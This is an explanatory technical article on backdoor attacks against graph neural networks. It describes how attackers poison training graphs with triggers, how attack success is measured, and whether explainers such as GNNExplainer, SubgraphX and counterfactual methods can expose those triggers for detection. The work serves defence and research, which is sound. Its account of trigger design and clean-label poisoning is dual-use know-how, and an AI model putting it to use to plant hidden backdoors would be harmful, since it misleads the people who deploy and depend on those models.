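# Explaining backdoors in graph neural networks: why triggers are hard to see and which methods may reveal them

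## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network, and what would explaining it mean?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that link them and usually a list of numbers, called features, that describes each node. The nodes may be the atoms of a molecule, the accounts on a social network or the payments in a ledger, and the model predicts a label such as "toxic" or "fraudulent". A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker plants in the model between a pattern, called the trigger, and a label chosen in advance, called the target label. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary graphs but predicts the target label when a graph contains the trigger. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a backdoored drug-screening system that classifies a poisonous molecule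 as benign once the molecule's graph contains a small triangular trigger.

Accuracy on ordinary graphs barely changes, so a routine test will not expose the backdoor. Explainers score the nodes, edges or features behind a prediction, but in tests they rank the trigger at the top only some of the time. This is partly because of how a GNN computes, and partly because "explain" can mean several different things.

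### From a graph to a label

A GNN gives every node a representation, a vector of numbers that starts out as the node's features. It then updates all the representations in rounds, called layers. In each layer a node collects the current representations of its neighbours, combines them with its own, and transforms the result. This is message passing, and in the notation of Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, slightly condensed, one update reads

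$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(g^{(l)}\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right) W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ at layer $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $g^{(l)}$ aggregates representations, for instance by adding or averaging them. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer extends the reach by one edge, so after $K$ layers a node's representation depends only on the part of the graph within $K$ edges of it.

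In node classification, the model labels individual nodes within one large graph, using each node's final representation. In graph classification, it assigns a single label to a whole graph. A readout function, often a plain sum or average, first merges all the node representations into one vector, and a classifier then turns that vector into a label.

*Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on node classification as local, whereas in graph classification the trigger has to change the representation of the entire graph. An explanation of a node's classification therefore only has to consider the parts of the graph within $K$ edges of that node, while an explanation of a graph's classification has to consider the whole graph.

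### A ten-node example

The host graph is the graph into which the trigger is inserted. In this example, it is a ring of ten nodes, numbered 1 to 10 in order, each with the single feature 1. The trigger is a group of four nodes with an edge between every pair, six edges in all. Placing it on nodes 1, 3, 6 and 8 adds all six edges to the ring's original ten, because no two of these nodes were neighbours.

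A toy GNN for graph classification has two layers, and in each layer a node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. The readout sums the ten results, and the model predicts "harmless" if the total exceeds 150 and "harmful" otherwise. On the plain ring, every node holds 3 after the first layer and 9 after the second, so the total is 90 and the model predicts "harmful". With the trigger in place, nodes 1, 3, 6 and 8 have five neighbours each, so they hold 6 after the first layer and 30 after the second. Nodes 2 and 7, which each sit between two trigger nodes, end at 15, and the remaining four end at 12. The total is now 198, so the prediction changes to "harmless".

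The trigger nodes account for 84 of that rise of 108. The other 24 comes through six nodes whose own edges and features never changed, because message passing has carried the trigger's effect into every node of the graph.

The example is small, but so are some of the graphs used in experiments. Zheng and colleagues used triggers of at most four nodes, and the average graph in DBLP_v1, one of their sets of citation-style graphs, has 10.48 nodes. A group in which every pair of nodes has an edge is a very crude trigger, though. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that where such groups are rare in clean data, a defender could search for them. The example is useful here because anyone can see whether an explanation has found the trigger.

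### What the attacker plants

In the usual attack, the attacker slips the trigger into a small share of the training graphs and changes the labels of those graphs to the target label. Training then does the rest: the trigger is the one thing these graphs have in common, so the model comes to associate it with the target label. If $f$ is a model trained on clean data, $f_b$ the backdoored one, $m(G, g)$ the graph $G$ with trigger $g$ inserted and $y_t$ the target label, the attacker wants

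$$f_b(m(G, g)) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad f_b(G) = f(G)$$

for every clean graph $G$.

Two papers introduced this kind of attack, and each describes its attack as the first on GNNs. Zhang and colleagues worked on graph classification and poisoned the training data. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, also covered node classification, and they assumed that the attacker tampers with the parameters of a pre-trained model, which a user then downloads and adapts to their own task. This difference matters for explanation because the user who downloads a model doesn't have the poisoned graphs, which a victim of data poisoning could examine.

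The insertion step also varies. Zhang and colleagues picked existing nodes at random and replaced the links among them with the trigger's, as in the ring, where the graph still has ten nodes afterwards. (Had the choice fallen on nodes 1 to 4, three of the trigger's six edges would have been there already, and it would be debatable whether a good explanation should include them.) In node classification the attacker more often attaches the trigger to a victim node as extra nodes, which is how Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, define it. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) gives the matrix form:

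$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & C^T \\ C & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ F \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix $A$ records the host graph's edges and $X$ its node features. $B$ holds the edges inside the trigger, $C$ the edges between trigger and host, and $F$ the features of the trigger's nodes. Attaching the four-node trigger to node 1 of the ring by a single edge gives a graph with fourteen nodes. The trigger can then change a two-layer GNN's prediction for node 1 and, more weakly, for nodes 2 and 10, but node 6 is too far away to be affected.

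### How well a backdoor works

Researchers describe a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly. (The 2021 paper calls this "backdoor accuracy" and keeps "clean accuracy" for a model without a backdoor; later work has settled on the usage here.) Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the target label:

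$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[f_b(G_i) = y_t\right]$$

where $G_1, \dots, G_m$ are the test graphs with the trigger inserted. It is normal to leave out graphs whose true label is the target label anyway, since they would count as successes for nothing.

Zhang and colleagues backdoored a model that was trained to tell fake Twitter users from genuine ones. Its clean accuracy was 69%, against 71% for a model trained on clean data, and its ASR was 82%. Backdoored models typically show this combination of a small, easily missed loss of accuracy and a trigger that usually works.

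The ASR should be compared with a baseline, though, which the same paper reports. Without the trigger, the backdoored Twitter model mistakenly gave the target label to 28% of the same test graphs. On a set of Bitcoin transactions, the figure was 45% without the trigger and 78% with it. So as many as half of the Bitcoin "successes", or somewhat more, could be graphs on which the trigger changed nothing. If an explainer highlights something other than the trigger on such a graph, it may well be right.

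Node classification tends to be harder to attack than graph classification. Xi and colleagues reached an attack success rate of at least 91.4% in their graph-classification tasks. In node classification on single large networks, they reached 89.7% for Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% for Facebook pages.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed random subgraph. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs by its number of nodes $t$ and its density $\rho = 2e / (t(t-1))$, the share of possible edges that are present, where $e$ is the number of edges. Their default density is 0.8, with the edges drawn at random. The trigger in the ring has $\rho = 1$, the maximum.

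A motif trigger is based on motifs, which are small subgraphs that occur in a type of network much more often than chance would produce. Zheng and colleagues considered all the connected shapes with three or four nodes. Some of these triggers look natural, but on NCI1, a set of small molecules, the shapes that never occur in the data gave higher success rates than the ones that do. A pattern is easier for a model to associate with a label when nothing else looks like it.

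Other triggers have no fixed shape. Xi and colleagues trained a second network to produce a separate trigger for each input graph, with edges and features adapted to that graph. Two graphs can therefore activate the same backdoor without sharing any particular subgraph, so there may be no single trigger to find.

A feature-only trigger changes node features but no edges. The trigger in *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alters the values of a limited number of a node's features. An explainer that scores only edges cannot show such a trigger.

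Clean-label triggers differ in how the attacker plants them rather than in what they look like. The attacker cannot change any labels, and so places the trigger only in training examples that already have the target label. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports that an early version for graph classification used fixed random subgraphs as triggers. Because these examples are correctly labelled, their ordinary content already justifies the label, and the model can learn that content and give the trigger almost no weight. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect on Pubmed, a citation network, with four attacks restricted to clean labels. With 100 poisoned nodes, the ASR ranged from 22.2% to 71.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Tripling the number of poisoned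 nodes raised no attack's ASR by as much as one percentage point. If a clean-label trigger is missing from an explanation, the explainer may have missed it, or the model may never have used it.

### What "explaining the backdoor" could mean

Go back to the ring with the trigger on it, which the toy model has just labelled harmless. Someone asks why.

They may want to know which part of this input caused the prediction. Guan and colleagues write the task as a search for the best small subgraph:

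$$G^* = \arg\max_{|G'| \le \Omega} \text{Score}(G, G', f)$$

An explanatory subgraph is the subgraph $G'$ of the input $G$, with size at most $\Omega$, that best preserves what mattered to the model $f$. Someone who suspects that some graphs in a training set carry a trigger can train a model on the set and look for this subgraph in each prediction. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) notes that in a backdoored model one might expect the explanatory subgraph to be the trigger.

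The six added edges are the obvious explanation for the ring's prediction, and they are necessary for it, since deleting them returns the total to 90 and restores the label "harmful". But the trigger is not sufficient. When the model is given only the four trigger nodes and their six edges, the total is 64, well short of 150. Even in a toy example, then, a method that looks for what is necessary for a prediction and a method that looks for what is sufficient to produce it can disagree about the trigger.

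Someone who receives a trained model may have no poisoned graph to examine, and so no suspicious prediction to explain. They instead need a model-level explanation, which describes the pattern the model associates with a label in general. Xi and colleagues describe this kind of inspection as a search for abnormal "shortcut" patterns in the space of possible inputs. They expect it to be difficult because graphs are discrete and the shortcut may vary from one graph to the next.

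The correct explanation may not be the trigger here either. In the toy model, the total always equals the sum of (number of neighbours + 1)² over all nodes. Replacing edges 1–3 and 4–5 with 1–4 and 3–5 in the ring with its trigger leaves every node with as many neighbours as before, so the total is still exactly 198. But nodes 1 and 3 are no longer joined, so the fully joined group of four is gone. The model responds to a few nodes having many neighbours, and the trigger is one way to produce that.

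In a 2021 experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared a single fixed trigger with a new random trigger for each graph, keeping size and density the same. On the Twitter data, the attack success rate was 82% with the fixed trigger and 81% with the random ones. They suspect that the random triggers were similar enough in structure for the model to treat them as the same trigger. If so, an inspector who recovers a small, dense subgraph has described the backdoor accurately, even if the attacker never used that exact subgraph.

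The remaining request concerns the computation inside the model: which weights and intermediate representations turn the trigger into the target label. A researcher who studies what a network has learned would ask this. For the toy the full answer fits in a sentence. The first layer counts neighbours, the second layer and the readout together add up the squares of those counts, and a cutoff does the rest. For a trained model nobody can read the answer off like that, but Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, work out part of it for node classification with a simplified, linear form of message passing. The trigger shifts the representation of a victim node $v$ by

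$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u (\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu})\, x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\, \Delta x_u$$

where $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $\Delta x_u$ is any change the attacker made to it, and $\pi_{vu}$ and $\pi'_{vu}$ are the weights with which $u$'s features reach $v$ before and after the attack. The first sum is the effect of changed edges and the second that of changed features, so a feature-only trigger works entirely through the second. For a small shift to make the target label more likely, it must point in the right direction:

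$$\langle w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v,\ \Delta h_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $w_{y_t}$ is the classifier's weight vector for the target label, and $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of all labels' weight vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each label. This shows where the trigger must push the final representation, but not which parts of a trained, non-linear network cause that shift, or whether those parts are also used for ordinary predictions.

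The questions a person can ask about a backdoor also depend on their access to the model. In their survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, Yang, Li and Li (2024) distinguish defenders who observe only inputs and outputs from those who can also examine weights and intermediate representations. Defenders with only inputs and outputs can still delete edges and rerun the model, and can make some progress this way with a single suspicious graph. Tracing the model's computation requires access to its internals.

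## How do explainers decide which part of a graph mattered?

The simplest way to explain a prediction is to delete some edges and run the model again, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The ten-node ring with its trigger has 16 edges, so there are 65,536 possible sets of edges to keep, and a graph with 60 edges has more than a billion billion. Explainers avoid this exhaustive search. Some look for what is sufficient for the prediction, and others for what is necessary.

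### GNNExplainer

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or deleting it, so a message might pass along an edge at 30% strength. These numbers form a soft mask. A small change in the mask causes a small change in the model's output, so gradient descent can tune all the numbers together while the model stays fixed.

The formal goal is to find the small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction:

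$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, a random variable with the probabilities the model assigns, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $H(Y)$ is constant because the model is already trained, so the task is to minimize the second term by finding a subgraph that leaves the model as certain as possible.

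Certainty alone isn't quite the right target, since a model can be certain of a different label. To explain why the model chose the label $\hat{y}$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy for that label. With the penalties added, the loss is roughly

$$\min_{M, F} \; -\log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X \odot F\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j)} m_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_{(i,j)} H(m_{ij}) + R(F)$$

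where $A$ is the matrix of edges, $X$ holds the node features and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of $M$ into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the mask value $m_{ij}$ for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. $F$ is a second mask, over features, and $R(F)$ stands for its own penalties.

The first term is small when the masked graph still gets the label $\hat{y}$ with high probability. Keeping the whole graph would achieve that, so the size penalty $\lambda_1 \sum m_{ij}$ adds to the total for every edge that stays switched on. Suppose that a trained backdoored GNN assigns the target label a probability of 0.98 for the ring with its trigger, and 0.96 when only the six trigger edges remain. (These numbers are illustrative; the toy model from the previous section outputs only a label.) Switching off the other ten edges raises the first term from 0.020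 to 0.041. It also lowers the size penalty by 0.05, at the weight of 0.005 per edge that Ying and colleagues used, so the smaller mask has the lower total.

The entropy penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. A value of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, while a value of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. Without this penalty, the optimiser could give every edge a mask value near 0.5, which wouldn't show which edges mattered.

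The feature mask has one entry per feature, shared by all the nodes, so it can identify a suspicious feature but not the node that carries it. To remove a feature, the method replaces it with values drawn from the data rather than with zero, because zero may itself be informative. Downer and colleagues build a detector on GNNExplainer, and they write GNNExplainer's objective with a mask over nodes instead of features and a single weight for all the penalties.

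After 100 to 300 rounds of optimisation, the result is a list of numbers that still has to be turned into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues do this by finding the highest cut-off at which the remaining edges form an explanation of at least a chosen size. For graph classification, they then report the largest connected piece. They set the size to that of the known correct answer on synthetic data, and to 10 on real data. Someone inspecting a suspicious graph doesn't know how big the trigger is. If they choose a size of ten edges and the trigger has six, at least four of the reported edges are not part of the trigger.

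The method also only approximates the mutual information in its formula. It treats edges as independent, so a mask cannot represent "keep either this edge or that one". It also replaces the average entropy over many possible subgraphs with the entropy of one averaged graph, which is valid only if the model is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but justify the step by its results.

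Those results came mostly from graphs where the important edges were already known. One set had 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random network, and a node's label depended on its position in a house. GNNExplainer ranked the right edges more accurately than the alternatives, by 17.1% on average over four such sets. A planted house is similar to a planted trigger, so there is good reason to expect the method to work on backdoors.

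A search for a sufficient set of edges can return most of the graph when the trigger works only in combination with the host graph. In the toy model, the smallest set that preserves the "harmless" label contains 13 of the 16 edges, because the total must stay above 150. Several sets of 13 edges preserve the label, and some omit one of the trigger's edges.

### PGExplainer: one network for many graphs

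GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept much the same objective but trained a single small network, PGExplainer, to produce the masks. For each edge, the network takes the final representations $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two nodes that the edge joins and outputs a score:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

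MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary feed-forward network. When the task is to explain the label of one node $v$, the MLP also receives $z_v$, since an edge may matter for one node and not for another. A higher score means a higher probability of keeping the edge. During training, the method draws random soft masks from these probabilities, runs the GNN on the masked graphs and adjusts the MLP so that the GNN still makes its original predictions. It trains on a whole collection of graphs at once.

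Explaining a new graph then takes one pass through the network. Luo and colleagues measured PGExplainer at up to 108 times the speed of GNNExplainer. They also reported that it ranked the correct edges better, by up to 24.7% in graph classification. In a set of molecules, PGExplainer highlighted whole nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), which are known to cause mutations. GNNExplainer highlighted only part of a nitro group, along with carbon rings, which are common in both classes.

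The shared network has its own drawbacks for finding backdoors. It scores only edges, so it misses triggers that change only features. It also requires access to the model's internal representations. Finally, it applies one scoring rule to every graph, learned from the whole collection. If few of those graphs contain a trigger, the trigger may have little influence on the rule.

### SubgraphX and Shapley values

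The highest-scoring edges in a mask may be scattered over the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proposed SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs and scores each one as a whole.

The search starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remainder is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, the method keeps only the largest piece. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, which the method explores using Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring removals that led to high scores before and giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 such walks per graph and reported the best subgraph found.

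The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the winnings are the model's output for the predicted label. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ is one player, and every node outside it is another. With $P$ as the set of all players, the Shapley value is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

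The bracket is the difference that the subgraph makes when it joins a group $S$ of other nodes. The weights make the sum an average over all orders in which the players could join. This is the only way to divide the winnings that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

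The toy model is small enough to work this out exactly. SubgraphX treats a node as absent by setting its features to zero and leaving the edges alone. Under that rule, each trigger node contributes 30 to the total of 198, nodes 2 and 7 contribute 15 each, and the other four contribute 12 each. "Harmless" counts as 1 and "harmful" as 0. Without the trigger, the six ordinary nodes total 78, below the cut-off of 150. The trigger contributes 120, so the total passes the cut-off only when at least three ordinary nodes are also present. If the trigger and the ordinary nodes are added in random order, the trigger is equally likely to follow any number of ordinary nodes from zero to six, and it changes the label in four of those seven cases. Its Shapley value is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57, and each ordinary node gets 1/14. If node 2 replaces node 8 in the subgraph, the value drops to 1/2, so the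 score favours the real trigger over that near miss.

A method that fed only the trigger to the toy model would give the trigger no credit, since it isn't sufficient on its own. Shapley values do better because they also test the subgraph together with other parts of the graph.

The exact formula requires a model run for every possible group of nodes. Yuan and colleagues reduce the number of runs by counting only nodes within reach of the subgraph's message passing and averaging over 100 random groups. Even so, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an experimental survey, describes SubgraphX as unusable on large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially. However, the method needs only the model's outputs.

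### Gradient sensitivity

The approach that takes the least computation is to calculate how fast the model's output would change if each input changed slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation used to train neural networks, gives this derivative, or gradient, for every edge and feature.

The gradient of the toy model's total ranks the edges correctly. It is 24 for each trigger edge, 18 for each ring edge that touches a trigger node and 12 for the two remaining edges. Deleting one of these edges lowers the total by 22, 16 or 10 respectively, so the gradient also approximates the size of each effect. But the label depends on a cut-off of 150, and the total stays far above that when any edge changes slightly, so the gradient of the label is zero for every edge.

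Trained models have a milder form of this problem, called saturation. When a prediction is already close to certain, small changes to an input barely affect it, however important that input is. Ying and colleagues argue that graphs worsen the problem because an edge is either present or absent, and a gradient may be large only over a tiny range between the two. In their comparison, GNNExplainer found ring-shaped motifs in molecules, but a gradient method missed them.

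### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that makes the model predict something else. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for one by deleting edges around a node. Their method also trains a mask, but it rounds every entry to 0 or 1 before running the model, and its loss has the opposite aim to GNNExplainer's:

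$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

The first term lowers the probability of the original label until the prediction flips, then becomes zero. The second counts the deleted edges. After 500 rounds, the method keeps the smallest set of deleted edges it has found that flips the prediction, so users don't have to choose the explanation's size in advance.

On three synthetic networks with planted motifs, the method deleted fewer than three edges on average. Of the explanations that the researchers could check against a motif, at least 94% involved only edges inside it. But for between 7% and 39% of the nodes, the method found no deletions that changed the prediction.

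An explanation can be too small to show a trigger. In the toy model, it takes at least three deletions to return the ring to "harmful". Deleting three trigger edges in a chain (1–3, 3–6 and 6–8) lowers the total to 136, which is enough. Deleting 1–3, 6–8 and 4–5, which is not a trigger edge, lowers it to 144, which is also enough. Both sets are correct counterfactual explanations, but each shows at most half of the trigger.

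Deletion also cannot explain every prediction. The plain ring gets the label "harmful" because its total is too low, and removing edges only lowers it further. Adding four edges from node 1 to nodes it was not already joined to would raise the total to 158 and flip the label.

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A model approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly three connections, so only a new connection can change the decision. The method can add or delete edges, but there are far too many absent edges to consider them all. It therefore takes candidate additions from an existing attack algorithm designed to find the few new edges most likely to change a node's label. It takes candidate deletions from the node's neighbourhood.

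Each candidate edge then gets a number between −1 and 1. Above 0.5 the method adds the edge, below −0.5 it deletes the edge, and in between it does nothing. The loss has three parts:

$$\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{dist} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{plau}$$

The first two work as in CF-GNNExplainer. The third penalises edits as implausible if they sharply change how many neighbours a node has or how interconnected those neighbours are. A final step drops any edit that isn't needed to flip the prediction.

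In one test on Cora, a citation network, ATEX-CF flipped 70% of the predictions with an average of 1.8 edits. When the researchers penalized additions so heavily that the method couldn't use them, the share fell to 42%. Compared with nine other methods on six datasets, ATEX-CF had the best average rank on every measure except running time.

An explainer's ability to add edges matters for backdoors because an attacker can also remove them. The original random-subgraph attack replaces the links among the chosen nodes, so a missing edge can be part of the trigger. Methods that only delete or mask existing edges cannot identify that missing edge. ATEX-CF, however, handles only node classification and does not change features.

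However, explainers with more freedom to edit a graph can be worse at identifying the part that mattered. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) tested several counterfactual methods, though not ATEX-CF, on four sets of graphs in which a planted motif determined the label. For three methods that both add and delete edges, between 26% and 44% of the edits touched the motif, compared with between 59% and 97% for CF², which only deletes edges. Edits can evidently flip a model's prediction for reasons that have little to do with why the model made it, so a counterfactual explanation of a backdoored prediction can miss the trigger.

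Results also vary between studies. Lucic and colleagues found a counterfactual for 79% of the nodes in a network of trees and cycles, while Villia and colleagues, using the same method on the same kind of network, found one for only 39%. On the network with planted houses, Villia and colleagues found counterfactuals for 100% of the nodes, compared with 61% for Lucic and colleagues.

### Fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

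With a planted motif, researchers can compare an explanation with the right answer. On real data they usually have to test the explanation on the model itself. If $f(G)$ is the probability of the predicted label for the whole graph and $G_S$ is the explanatory subgraph, then

$$\text{fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S), \qquad \text{fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(G_S)$$

Fidelity+ is the fall in probability when the subgraph is removed, so a high value means the prediction depended on the subgraph. Fidelity− is the fall in probability when only the subgraph is kept, so a low value means the subgraph is enough by itself to produce the prediction.

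In the illustration above, the trained GNN gives a probability of 0.98 for the ring with its trigger and 0.96 for the explanatory subgraph alone. Suppose it gives 0.15 when that subgraph is removed, and that for a clean graph it gives 0.90 for the whole graph, 0.70 without the explanatory subgraph and 0.65 for the subgraph alone. All six numbers are illustrative.

| | Whole graph | Without subgraph | Subgraph alone | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
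|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with trigger | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Clean graph | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The backdoored prediction depends on one small part of the graph, while the clean prediction depends on evidence spread more widely. Some detectors use fidelity+ minus fidelity− as an "explainability score", which here is 0.81 for the graph with the trigger and −0.05 for the clean one. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead describes the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, which is 0.90 and 0.32 for the same two graphs.

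Real backdoors may be less clear-cut than the toy model's. The toy model's trigger is necessary but not sufficient, so both fidelities equal 1 when they are computed from labels instead of probabilities.

Readers who compare papers should check the definitions, because names and signs differ:

- Fidelity− can fall below zero when the subgraph alone gives a stronger prediction than the whole graph, and *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) counts this as a good result. Downer and colleagues take absolute values, which hides the sign. They also measure distances between whole probability vectors and the true label. With two labels, this multiplies the values in the table by about 1.4.
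- *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) nearly swaps the names. There, fidelity+ tracks the prediction as important elements return to an empty graph, and fidelity− tracks it as they are removed.
- Lucic and colleagues use "fidelity" for the share of predictions that stay the same after the edit, so for them low is good.

Smaller explanation subgraphs tend to have lower fidelity+ and higher fidelity−, so *FlowX* (2022) recommends comparing methods only at similar sizes. The scores also depend on whether "removing" a node means setting its features to zero or deleting it. In the toy model, keeping only the trigger gives a total of 120 if the other nodes' features are set to zero, but 64 if those nodes are deleted. With a cut-off of 100, whether the trigger counts as sufficient therefore depends on the convention used.

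### Outputs, assumptions and costs

Guan and colleagues timed their backdoor detector with three of these explainers on the same three sets of graphs, and the first three rows show their results. The figure for CF-GNNExplainer comes from Villia and colleagues, who used different data and hardware.

| Method | Output | Main assumption | Access needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | A score for each edge | One scoring rule suits all graphs | Representations and gradients | 0.6–1.1 s per graph |
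| GNNExplainer | A weight for each edge and feature | Edges can be weighted independently | Gradients | 6.0–6.4 s per graph |
| SubgraphX | One connected subgraph | The important part is connected and small | Outputs only | 23–88 s per graph |
| Gradient sensitivity | A score for each edge or feature | Tiny changes predict the effect of deletion | Gradients | One backward pass |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Edges to delete | The smallest flip is informative | Gradients | 1.0–2.5 s per node |

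These differences add up over a whole training set. Screening 2,000 graphs one at a time would take the detector about 21 minutes with PGExplainer, 3.3 hours with GNNExplainer and 13 hours with SubgraphX, if the graphs were like those in AIDS, a dataset of small molecules. SubgraphX also slows down the most on larger graphs. Its time per graph nearly quadrupled between AIDS and a dataset of proteins with about twice as many nodes per graph, while GNNExplainer's rose by 6%.

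The extra time can produce a better explanation. On 50 molecules, Yuan and colleagues measured a fidelity+ of 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The comparison somewhat favours SubgraphX, because it scores subgraphs higher when removing them lowers the prediction, which is what fidelity+ measures. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimise for preserving the prediction when the rest of the graph is down-weighted, which is closer to what fidelity− measures.

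All five methods need a particular prediction to explain, so none of them can give a model-level explanation.

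## Do explainers pick out the trigger in a backdoored model?

Explainers have found the complete trigger in some graphs and missed most of it in others. Much of the evidence consists of pictures of individual graphs, and the few counts that exist come from node classification.

Some defences assume that explainers can find the trigger. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, assume that the most influential subgraph of a suspicious graph is the trigger and delete it, though they expect importance to spread thinly over a large trigger. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DMGNN*, search for triggers with counterfactual explanations, but warn that one input can have several such explanations, so deleting only one may leave part of the trigger behind.

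### Explanations of individual graphs

Downer and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They backdoored GNNs for graph classification and drew the subgraphs that three explainers kept for sample graphs from three datasets. GNNExplainer's results were:

- On MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, it kept all six trigger edges, and the only nodes it kept were trigger nodes.
- On PROTEINS, a set of protein structures, it kept a mixture of trigger and clean parts.
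- On DBLP, it kept all the trigger nodes and some clean ones, but dropped most of the trigger edges.

PGExplainer was similarly inconsistent. So was CaptumExplainer, which applies general-purpose attribution methods from a software library called Captum.

The DBLP result is a success for finding the trigger's nodes but a failure for finding its edges, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the graph. Suppose an explainer reports all four trigger nodes in the ten-node ring, but only two of the six trigger edges, 1–3 and 6–8. Deleting those two edges lowers the toy model's total from 198 to 154, which is above the cut-off of 150, so the backdoor still works. Deleting the four nodes removes the whole trigger, but also removes eight of the ring's ten original edges.

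Guan and colleagues reported more encouraging results. They ran SubgraphX on MUTAG molecules that contained triggers of three or four nodes, and in the pictures they published, the subgraphs it returned closely matched the triggers. Chance is unlikely to explain the match, because the average MUTAG molecule has 18 nodes, so four nodes picked at random would include, on average, fewer than one node of a four-node trigger. Guan and colleagues say the match occurs because the model relies almost entirely on the trigger when one is present.

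### Why the pictures might differ

The two teams' experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Downer and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explainers pictured | GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CaptumExplainer | SubgraphX |
| Datasets pictured | MUTAG, PROTEINS, DBLP | MUTAG |
| Limit on explanation size | A weak penalty | At most 4 nodes |
| Training | Ordinary | A special loss |
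| Share of training graphs poisoned | 20% | 10% |
| Trigger size | 2–12 nodes across the main experiments | 3 or 4 nodes |

GNNExplainer and SubgraphX both found the trigger on MUTAG, the only dataset for which both teams show pictures. The clearest failures are on PROTEINS and DBLP, for which Guan and colleagues show no pictures. The disagreement may therefore be due to the choice of dataset as much as the choice of explainer.

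Still, SubgraphX had favourable settings. Its four-node limit closely matched the trigger's size, which a defender would not normally know. It also considered only connected subgraphs, which helped because these triggers were usually connected. If each possible edge is present with a probability of 0.8, the density that Guan and colleagues used, a random trigger is connected about 90% of the time with three nodes and 97% with four.

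Downer and colleagues, by contrast, set GNNExplainer's size penalty to 0.0001 per edge, a fiftieth of the original method's 0.005. In the earlier ring example, the trigger alone scored better than the whole graph under the original penalty. Under the weaker one, dropping the ten host edges reduces the total penalty by only 0.001 but lowers the probability by 0.021, so the whole graph scores better. The explanation then contains the trigger without singling it out, which may be what happened on PROTEINS.

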